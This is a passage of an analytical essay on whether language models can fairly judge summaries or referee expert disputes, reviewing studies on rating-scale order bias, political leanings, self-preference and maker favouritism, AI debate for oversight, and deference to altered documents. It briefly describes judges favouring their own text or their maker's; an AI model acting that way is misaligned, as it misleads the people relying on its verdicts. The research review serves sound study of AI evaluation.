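A reversal suggests that the judge sees no clear difference. Allowing the judge to declare a tie can reveal this more directly. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how often a judge would have called a tie. A judge that picks each of two summaries half the time may consider them equally fair, or it may have strong but changeable opinions about which is better.

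### The order of a rating scale

Scoring one summary at a time avoids the question of which text comes first, but the possible scores are still listed in some order. Many prompts include a rubric, which lists the scores and describes what each one means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, suspected that judges treat this list like a multiple-choice question and favour scores in certain positions.

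They tested six open-weight models on four collections of texts, one of which consisted of news summaries. For a five-point scale, they listed the scores in ten different orders, so that each score appeared exactly twice in every place. A judge that ignored the order would choose each place 20 per cent of the time, whatever scores the summaries deserved. These are the results for three of the judges on the news summaries:

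| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The most common layout lists the scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Gemma-3-27B would tend to give a summary a higher fairness score with this layout than with the 5 listed first, while GPT-OSS-20B would tend to give it a lower one. In the collections with several answers to the same prompt, changing the order of the scores changed which answer ranked first for between 15 and 41 per cent of prompts.

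When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as a summary's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores. The same could happen when a critic asks a model to rate faithfulness, coverage, strength of commitment and charity together, although Xu and colleagues did not test those four.

A simpler scale doesn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two, three, five and nine score options. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and strongest with two or nine. Even a model choosing only between "fair" and "unfair" may therefore answer differently if "unfair" is listed first.

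## Do models favour positions they hold or texts like their own?

Even if a user swaps the order of two summaries and removes the names from the prompt, the model judging them may still favour one side of the dispute. A model that tends to support mandatory testing of AI, for example, might be more lenient towards the expert than towards her critic. This worry combines three claims: models express political leanings, these leanings affect how they judge arguments, and the leanings also affect whether they find a summary fair. There is strong evidence that models express leanings, and reasonable evidence that leanings affect how they judge arguments, although most of the latter comes from small or old models. There is very little evidence about whether leanings affect verdicts on summaries. A model with a leaning may still judge summaries fairly, just as a person with firm views can report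 an opponent's position accurately.

### What leanings do models express?

Saying that a model leans left or right describes a pattern in its answers, without assuming that it believes anything. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three political questionnaires to 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model completed each questionnaire ten times. On the Political Compass, the best known of the three, 96 per cent of the models scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. "Libertarian" may be the wrong word, because the models' scores on that axis had almost no correlation (0.03) with another questionnaire's measure of attitudes to authority, but a correlation of 0.72 with its measure of cultural progressivism.

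A common objection to these questionnaires is that the answers shift when researchers reword the prompt, as Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024. Sakhawat and colleagues therefore gave seven models the same questionnaires with ten different introductions. Differences between the models accounted for 90 to 98 per cent of the variation in scores, and the introductions for less than 2 per cent. This answers only part of the objection, because the questions were not reworded. The same shifts between introductions would also have made up a larger share of the variation if the models' views had been more similar.

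Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures instead of answering a questionnaire. Each model did this in as many of six languages as it supported. In a new conversation, the same model read its own description and rated how positive the writer seemed about the person. Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders than American models writing in English, and less favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Language explains part of this gap, since the same model's assessments changed between languages, but models from different regions also differed in their average assessments.

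These differences could arise from a company's choice of training text without anyone intending them. Later training can also shift a model's political position. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, where negative numbers mean left, Sakhawat and colleagues found that the larger of two Llama 3 models scored −0.49 before its developers trained it to follow instructions and −4.24 afterwards.

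A model's overall political leaning reveals little about which side it favours in a particular dispute. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on bills and court cases and answer survey questions, then compared them with American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate only because their strong positions on different topics cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. A critic therefore can't use a model's score on a general questionnaire to tell whether the model favours mandatory testing of AI.

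A model's leanings in one task also may not carry over to another. When Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy with a model, they detected no effect on the voters' views unless the model had instructions to argue for one side.

### Do leanings affect how models judge arguments?

A model that declines to take sides when it answers a question may still pick a side when it judges. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions that divide people. Each model took three roles:

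1. As an answerer, it could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
2. As a judge, it read a short argument for each side, both written by another copy of itself. It either compared the two, with a tie allowed, or scored each separately.
3. In a debate, two copies argued for three rounds and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

On controversial public questions, the models were neutral far less often when they judged arguments than when they answered the questions. The share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when they compared two arguments, 46 to 68 points lower when they scored each argument separately, and 35 to 75 points lower after a debate.

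A judge with no opinion on a question can still find one of two essays better argued, so what looks like hidden partisanship here may be a judgement of quality. The prompts asked the judges to consider qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, so a tie was the right verdict only if the arguments were equally good. When the researchers replaced the arguments with bare answers such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores and became extremely neutral.

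Radharapu and colleagues also varied which models debated. As judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8 to 11 per cent of debates whichever model argued, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62 to 65 per cent. The researchers conclude that a judge's stance is probably inherent. Their figures show that each judge has its own threshold for calling a tie, but not that it keeps choosing the same side.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, checked which side won. They first asked four models about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer. The models then debated each other, sometimes for the position they had chosen and sometimes against it, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In debates where both models wrote at the same time, each pair argued both sides of every question, and the judge read the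 arguments in both orders. The judge's verdicts on a question agreed with each other 84.5 per cent of the time, which suggests that something besides debating skill favoured one position.

Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior views played a substantial part. But they didn't measure those views, and some positions are easier to defend, especially in dilemmas where one option is clearly worse.

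The debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for the position they had chosen beforehand. This may be because models argue better for views they express themselves, or because the judge shared those views, which is plausible since most models have similar leanings.

The researchers then had a second judge, GPT-5-chat, rate specific qualities of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own position. GPT-5-chat usually preferred the arguments against, finding them clearer and more relevant, whereas the judge that picked winners had favoured arguments for the debaters' own views. The judges were different models, so the type of question may not explain the difference, but the result is a reason to ask a judge about particular qualities instead of who is right.

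*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, simulated users with different political outlooks each defended both the progressive and the conservative position on 62 propositions. For instance, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because the state is overreaching. The researchers measured how often a model endorsed the user's argument by the fifth turn.

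| User's outlook | Defending the progressive position | Defending the conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right | 45.9% | 10.8% |

The models endorsed progressive positions more often than conservative ones, whoever defended them. They also endorsed the left-wing user more often than the radical right-wing user when both defended the same position. The gap between left-wing and ordinary right-wing users was smaller, at 13.6 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The users gave different reasons for the same conclusion, so the models may have been responding to the reasons rather than to who the user seemed to be. Five people checked a sample of the arguments for comparable quality, which makes it less likely that the right-wing ones were worse.

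Agreeing with whoever is speaking doesn't explain the pattern either. Elbouanani and colleagues also showed the models both sides of real debates from the website Debate.org. The models preferred the left-wing participant in 61 per cent of eligible comparisons and the right-wing one in 33 per cent. The models and the original human voters picked the same winner only 57 per cent of the time, and the voters' choices depended much less on the debaters' politics.

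The leaning was also easy to change. The researchers gave copies of two of the models further training on articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose political content leans more to the right. The smaller model endorsed left-wing users 13.1 points more often than right-wing users after training on Wikipedia, but 1.2 points less often after training on Grokipedia. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. A judge's leaning on a topic may therefore change when its developer releases a new version.

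### From arguments to summaries

Judging a summary mainly requires comparing two texts, while endorsing an argument requires some view of its merits. A judge could reject the expert's case for testing and still see that S2 turns her "perhaps" into an expectation. The judge's own position could matter most where the comparison requires interpretation, such as deciding which of her points are important or which reading of an ambiguous phrase is reasonable.

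Whether the bias makes a judge too strict or too lenient would depend on the summary's fault. A judge that favours mandatory testing might be quick to flag S2, which makes the expert look extreme, but pass S5, because the arguments it adds seem an obvious part of her case. A judge that opposes testing might accept S4, which gives the expert's weakest argument, because the judge already rates her position as weak. Two such judges could disagree about nearly every summary even if they passed the same number.

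In a somewhat closer task from the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, the 26 models read the headline and opening paragraph of 1,063 news articles and rated their slant from far left to far right. The models recognised far-left articles more accurately than far-right ones, but their scores on the political questionnaires did not significantly predict their errors. If anything, this gap in accuracy was smaller for the more culturally progressive models (p = 0.066), the opposite of what one would expect if their leanings were distorting their ratings.

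That is weak evidence that leanings are harmless. With only 26 models, most of them with similar political leanings, a real effect would be hard to detect. The correct answers were ratings of whole news outlets, but a left-wing newspaper can publish a neutral article. Most importantly, recognising slant is a different task from checking a restatement against its source.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether models treat two countries differently in matched scenarios about international conflicts. A Claude model compares the two responses, scores five kinds of inconsistency from 0 to 3 and supports each score with quotations. Because this judge might favour one of the countries, the researchers also hid the countries' identities, which had only a minor effect on the scores. This is encouraging because the judge had to find and quote specific differences, much as it would when checking a summary.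 But it was looking for unequal treatment in two responses, not for misreporting.

Researchers could test this directly on summaries by pairing the expert's statement with a mirror image, in which another author sees a one in ten chance that mandatory testing will do great harm. They would first measure which position each judge supports, then plant the same faults in summaries of both statements. If a judge caught 80 per cent of the exaggerations of the position it favours but only 60 per cent for the position it opposes, its leaning would probably account for much of the 20-point gap. Differences in topic or wording could also contribute, so it would help to include judges with opposite leanings.

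### How developers test for even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political bias in their own models. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as one to defend Democratic health care policy and one to defend the Republican alternative. There are 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checks for three things:

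- **Even-handedness:** whether both replies are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a reply acknowledges counterarguments or uncertainty.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help with a request.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
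| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison was not quite equal, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Gemini still had the highest score, so the lack of instructions doesn't necessarily explain GPT-5's lower score.

Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. Human graders agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time in a similar exercise. Most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. If two graders each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent. Agreement of 92 per cent would then give a Cohen's kappa of (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

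OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scores each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) by checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

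The two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially those with liberal wording. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but that total includes replies on non-political subjects such as recipes and computer code. If one reply in 1,000 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent could mean that 10 per cent of political replies were biased.

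Both companies had a reason to want good results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". In the report accompanying Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model performed much like its earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity.

These tests measure how models write about politics, not how they judge other people's writing. Anthropic says that Claude should be able to pass the ideological Turing test, but its three measures don't test this. Two replies can be equally long, detailed and well argued even if neither side would recognise its own view in them.

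### When one side polishes its summary with AI

A judge with no opinion about the dispute may still prefer a certain kind of prose. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models (1 to 12 billion parameters) choose the better of two summaries of the same article, one written by a person and one by a model. The human summaries were all 95 to 105 words long, and the prompt for the model-written ones asked for 100 words, so length should have mattered little. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same.

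The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest judge chose the model's summary more often when the wording of the two differed more. The judges also preferred summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters, which suggests that they were responding to a feature of style that many models share.

Better content could also explain some of the preference, since the researchers didn't ask people which summary was better. Larger models may behave differently, since Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that the ones they tested rated human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness. The small models had to name the "best" summary, which leaves more room for style to influence the choice.

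Suppose the expert objects to the critic's summary and writes her own by hand, and the two ask a small model which is fairer. If the critic had a chatbot rewrite theirs, they may have an advantage unrelated to fairness. Light editing by the chatbot would probably help the critic less. Fang and colleagues had models rephrase human summaries while keeping long phrases intact, so that the two versions would be similar. The judges then contradicted themselves more often when the order of the summaries changed, so neither version had a stable advantage.

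Polishing can also change what a summary says. A chatbot asked to make S1 more persuasive might add reasons the expert never gave and turn it into something like S5. It might also delete "perhaps" to make a sentence crisper. If a judge then prefers the polished version, the critic could easily mistake that preference for confirmation that the summary is fair.

### When the judge's maker has a stake

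A judge may also favour text that it wrote, a tendency that Chae and colleagues call self-preference. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found signs of this in judges that handle both images and text, which tended to score their own answers higher. Some of those answers may have deserved the higher scores, so self-preference is hard to measure without an independent assessment of quality. Self-preference matters here if the critic asks a chatbot to draft a summary and then asks the same chatbot whether the summary is fair.

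A conflict of interest can also arise when people write every word themselves. The expert and her critic disagree about mandatory testing, which would bind the companies that make the judges. In other disputes, one of these companies is a party, such as when a former employee accuses it of neglecting safety. Its model could favour it because the company deliberately trained the model to do so, or because the training data included a lot of the company's own account of itself. The Grokipedia experiment shows that changing the training text can shift a model's political sympathies, but it doesn't show that any company has done this to protect its reputation.

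Anthropic's test offers a little evidence, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its maker's competitors as well as itself. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 slightly above both Claude models, so it did not simply favour its own company's models. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most as graders about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, where one reply was polite but did not do what the user had asked, or where one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer. This looks more like a stricter standard than favouritism, although a stricter standard also helps a company whose models meet it.

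The topics in both developers' tests, such as health care, come mainly from American politics and culture, so the results do not show how a model would judge an accusation against the company that built it.

Researchers could measure this by writing a statement in which an AI company defends its safety record, and a summary that exaggerates it. They would make two copies that differ only in the company's name, Anthropic or OpenAI, and give both to a Claude model and a GPT model. For each judge,

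*maker effect = P(flags the exaggeration when its maker is misreported) − P(flags it when the rival is misreported)*

Suppose Claude flags the exaggeration 80 per cent of the time when the company is Anthropic and 70 per cent when it is OpenAI, a maker effect of 10 points. This alone wouldn't prove favouritism, because the exaggeration might be more obvious when the company is Anthropic. In that case, GPT should also flag it more often for Anthropic, which would make its maker effect negative. But if GPT flags it 78 per cent of the time for OpenAI and 72 per cent for Anthropic, its maker effect is 6 points. The two effects average 8 points, and the names alone can't explain this because each judge is more protective of its own maker.

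## Can models referee a dispute between experts?

Suppose the AI expert and her critic agree to let a model referee their dispute. They could be asking it to do any of three jobs:

1. Check whether each of them has described the other's position fairly.
2. Judge who argued better.
3. Decide who is right about mandatory testing.

The verdicts can differ, because the critic could misreport the expert, argue clumsily and still be right that testing would do more harm than good. Checking summaries looks like the easiest job, since most of what the model needs is in the texts and it doesn't have to know how dangerous AI is. But researchers have mostly tested models on judging arguments and settling questions of fact, so some of the evidence about summaries has to come from those tasks.

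### What a fairness check needs to know

Comparing a summary with the original may not be enough to judge whether it is fair, because rival experts often use the same word differently. Suppose an expert writes about a "catastrophe". Her colleagues use the word for any accident that kills a thousand people, while her critic's readers reserve it for the end of civilisation. A summary that repeats her sentence exactly would mislead those readers, but a model that only looks for matching words would rate it fair.

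Experts also rarely state their whole position in one place. The invented expert's statement fits in a paragraph, but a real expert may have written papers, blog posts and a book, and given dozens of interviews. If the critic reports something she said in an interview and the model is given only her latest paper, the model will flag an accurate claim as unsupported. The verdict can therefore depend on which texts someone chooses to give the model.

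A summary can also be wrong because the expert has changed her view. If she had put the risk at one in three in an earlier paper, a critic who reports that figure would describe the paper accurately but misstate what she thinks now. Authors often revise a view without saying so, and the model has to detect that the later text replaces the earlier one.

Lawyers also have to decide which of two legal texts prevails. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union legal acts in which, for example, one act repeals, corrects or extends the other. On questions about implicit repeals, with both documents in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.8 per cent correctly, GPT-OSS 120B 92.5 per cent, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 62.1 per cent. Without any documents, Gemini and GPT-OSS answered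 only 70.5 and 62.6 per cent of all the questions correctly. A capable model can apparently work out which text prevails if it has both, but it is much less dependable from memory.

When a critic summarises the views of "supporters of mandatory testing" instead of one author, the two sides may also disagree about who speaks for the camp. The most radical supporter may be a weak man, while the most moderate may have little following. A model can report who said what, but it cannot learn from any text whom the camp accepts as a spokesperson. Asking the camp's members raises the earlier problem that people may endorse a flattering summary or reject an accurate one.

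### Judging who argued better

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches about 76 debate topics, such as whether to ban anonymous posts. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches. The others came from older automated systems, some of which strung together arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and the models rated the speeches on the same scale.

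The larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse. But the stronger models gave lower scores than people did, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave the speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

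Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models may be more decisive, or that averaging 15 people's scores smooths out the extremes. Averaging can't fully explain the difference, because it narrows the spread of the scores without raising their mean. Whatever the cause, a model can rank summaries correctly and still apply a different standard for a 3 than people do, so a critic whose summary gets a 2 from a model shouldn't assume that people would give it the same score.

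The best judge from each of five model families also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. GPT-4.1 may have written better speeches, or the judges may have preferred prose that resembled their own.

How well someone argues is also a poor guide to how fairly they describe their opponent's position. A speaker can win a debate with a caricature that the opponent fails to correct, and in the LoFa benchmark, straw men persuaded models more often than most other fallacies did. A referee asked only who argued better might therefore reward the side that misrepresented the other.

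### Deciding who is right

AI safety researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is correct. Researchers usually compare debate with using a single adviser, a model that argues for whichever answer it is assigned, right or wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on claims about Covid-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser. Each session had three rounds, and participants could ask questions. The table shows how often participants judged a claim correctly before and after each session.

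| Participants | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

The difference between the two methods was clear for people with mainstream views but not statistically significant for the sceptics. In the published version, Rahman and colleagues also include claims about climate change and report an advantage of 4 to 10 per cent for debate.

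A single adviser did the most harm when it argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one. Only 49 per cent of those sessions ended with the right answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) similarly reports that, on problems in programming, logic and mathematics, a full session with one adviser led to much more false agreement than either a debate or the adviser's opening argument alone. A referee who hears the critic's case at length and nothing from the expert is in the same position as someone with a single adviser.

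Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human participants. When the researchers gave it the background and Covid-19 beliefs of individual participants, its accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent if the debaters knew about this persona and 77.3 per cent if they didn't. It isn't clear why these beliefs, many of them mistaken, made the model more accurate.

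A larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues), found a difference between people and models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Across five experiments with 507 people, the researchers made sure that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. They gave several models the same task without telling them what to believe.

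| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. People who heard a single adviser instead of a debate went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

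The human result is less impressive than it looks. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the people who read a debate started well below that, so some of them could have improved by changing their answers at random. Judging from the percentages, the debate group also had only about 90 people and the adviser group about 80. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be luck.

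The paper's title could also mislead readers about the models. All five commercial models were far more accurate than people before and after the debate, so they had much less to correct. The study gives no reason to prefer a human referee on these questions, but it does show that reading a debate may not improve a model's answer and may make it worse.

To give the models something to correct, Carro and colleagues also told some of them to hold a false belief about the topic. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under this instruction fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. A model that keeps the false belief may simply be following its instructions, which isn't quite the same as a person being stubborn. But if a critic tells a model what to assume about an expert, the expert's own words may hardly change the model's judgement.

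Discussion among several judges didn't reliably help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones in panels of identical models, but more often wrong ones in panels of different models.

The researchers could look up the answers to all these questions. An answer key can't settle whether a one in ten risk justifies mandatory testing, because that depends partly on how people weigh safety against medical progress.

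### Models and human judges on the same cases

A court case is closer to a dispute between experts, because a judge reads written arguments from both sides and applies a stated standard. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an invented case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 American federal judges. A woman is badly injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law as described in the case caps such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

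The experiment varied the kind of legal test the judge had to use. Wyoming courts follow a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard that applies the law of whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The designers took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character, which made eight versions.

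GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and followed the law in all 200 decisions, while the human judges followed it in 52 per cent of theirs. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the sympathetic party. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in 100 per cent of its decisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92 per cent and GPT-4o in 90 per cent.

GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it always chose the state where the friends lived. It therefore followed the South Dakota standard every time and the Wyoming rule never. The overall score alone can't distinguish guessing from what the model did, which was to apply one principle consistently whether or not it was the law.

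Posner and Saran doubt that all of the human judges' "errors" were mistakes. They think South Dakota's standard, which lists several factors, allows a court to choose the law of the place of the accident. The judges also seemed reluctant to apply the cap, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her damages. Only 31 per cent applied it, when 46 per cent would have done so had they followed the law. They also had only 50 minutes and no law clerks. The comparison therefore measures agreement with the designers' reading of the law, which may not be the best one.

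The distinction between rules and standards also applies to summaries. "Does her statement support this claim?" is more like Wyoming's rule, while "Is this needlessly uncharitable?" is more like South Dakota's standard. GPT-5's perfect score suggests that a strong model can apply a clear criterion consistently, even when irrelevant details make one side more sympathetic. The score is weaker evidence that a model would interpret an open-ended criterion as a wise person would.

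An earlier experiment by the same researchers makes it harder to say what good judging is. In Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o decided an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges and a group of law students had also decided. When the precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40 per cent of the time. The students behaved much more like GPT-4o.

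Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, since few people would rather have a student than a judge decide their case. But they admit that no objective standard exists for who judges better, and students could be better at following precedent without being better at running a court. The students' literal-mindedness might be an advantage in checking a summary against a text.

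GPT-4o couldn't take in the full precedent and trial judgment, so it worked from summaries. Some newer models that read the full documents did respond to sympathy, unlike GPT-4o, possibly because the summaries had left out subtle cues. If a model referee works from summaries of the expert's papers, it could likewise miss qualifiers such as her "perhaps".

The researchers also told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should consider social consequences as well as legal rules. It again upheld the conviction, but this time gave social and practical reasons. Since the explanation changed while the verdict stayed the same, a thoughtful explanation is not good evidence of how a model referee reached its verdict.

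Changing the model can alter verdicts too. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* compares how two versions of Claude decided consumer complaints against a financial platform. The platform's win rate rose from 86 to 95 per cent with the newer version. In one case, a user disputed a charge of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022. The older version ruled for the user because the platform had produced no evidence that the user had authorised it. The newer version accepted the platform's defence.

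The newer version was stricter about who must prove what, which also matters in disputes about fairness. If the critic attributes a claim to the expert that could have come from a lost interview, a referee who expects the critic to produce the interview will call the summary unfair, but one who expects the expert to disprove the claim will accept the summary.

### When one side has the famous names

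Experts support their arguments with citations, and one side may be able to cite more eminent people. To find out whether models defer to misleading authorities, Molfetta and colleagues altered the legal documents in their test, changing dates, exceptions or the relationship between two acts so that the text implied a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

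| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The altered documents often led models to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right without any documents. Altering only a fifth of the passages cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88 per cent with genuine documents to 36 per cent.

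Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. They base this partly on an index in which *G* is a model's accuracy with genuine documents and *A* its accuracy with altered ones:

*index = 1 − (G − A) ÷ (1 − A) = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − A)*

A lower index is meant to show more deference. As the right-hand side shows, the index is the error rate with genuine documents divided by the error rate with altered ones. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.32 ÷ 0.682, or 0.47, and GPT-OSS 120B scores 0.075 ÷ 0.866, or 0.09. GPT-OSS scores lower mostly because it makes far fewer mistakes with genuine documents, which is not a fault. It also makes more mistakes with altered ones, so the evidence still supports the conclusion, but less strongly.

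The researchers also argue that the problem is worse in law than in medicine. That was true of GPT-OSS 120B, which still answered 54.8 per cent of medical questions correctly when the material was altered. But Llama 3.1 8B did much worse in medicine than in law, answering only 11.9 per cent of those medical questions correctly.

A model checking a summary should usually trust the text it is given. If the expert's statement gives a risk of one in ten, the model should accept that as her view, even if it learned a different figure in training. Trust becomes a problem when the text is someone else's account of her view. If the critic attaches an essay in which a Nobel laureate writes that she "wants AI development stopped", a deferential model might accept the laureate's account over her own words, "though not a halt".

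Molfetta and colleagues changed the content of the documents but not their authorship, so they didn't test whether a famous name adds weight. Brown and colleagues came closer when they found that hints attributed to a domain expert influenced a judge more than hints attributed to another model. The side with the famous names may therefore have an advantage when a model decides who is right. That advantage should be smaller when the model checks a summary of an expert's position, because the expert is a better source on her own view than any laureate, but only if the model treats her words as the better evidence.

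### Hanson's debates on policy

The economist Robin Hanson wants models to decide who is right. In *LLM-judged policy debates*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues roughly as follows:

1. In many areas of policy, the conventional wisdom conflicts with details that experts know.
2. People usually accuse experts who point this out of political bias, so the conventional wisdom survives.
3. Language models tend to repeat the conventional wisdom when someone simply asks about a policy, but they also know and understand most of those details.
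4. Models don't notice the conflict unless someone points it out, and even then they don't usually revise their general views.
5. At least for now, people are much less likely to accuse a model of political bias for reacting to the conflict.
6. A structured debate could therefore make a model face the conflict and give a verdict that people would accept.

Two debaters choose a claim and a model. Each of the three publishes an opening position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. By a deadline, each debater submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources, and the model replies with its own analysis and a new position. The model's position after three such rounds is the verdict. Hanson suggests the debaters might also train the model beforehand on a framework they both accept, such as economic efficiency, so they don't have to argue about it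 each time.

The first premise fits disputes between experts and the public better than disputes among experts. If economists broadly agree that a popular policy fails, a debater can cite their findings against the conventional wisdom. But the AI expert and her critic would each cite specialists, and the model would have to decide which to believe.

The evidence for the conclusion is mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims better after a debate than after hearing one side, but most of the models that Carro and colleagues tested did not significantly improve. Molfetta and colleagues' results suggest that documents can greatly change a model's judgment, whether or not they are accurate. Hanson's debates let an opponent expose a false citation in the next round, a safeguard those models lacked, but a false citation in the last round would go unanswered.

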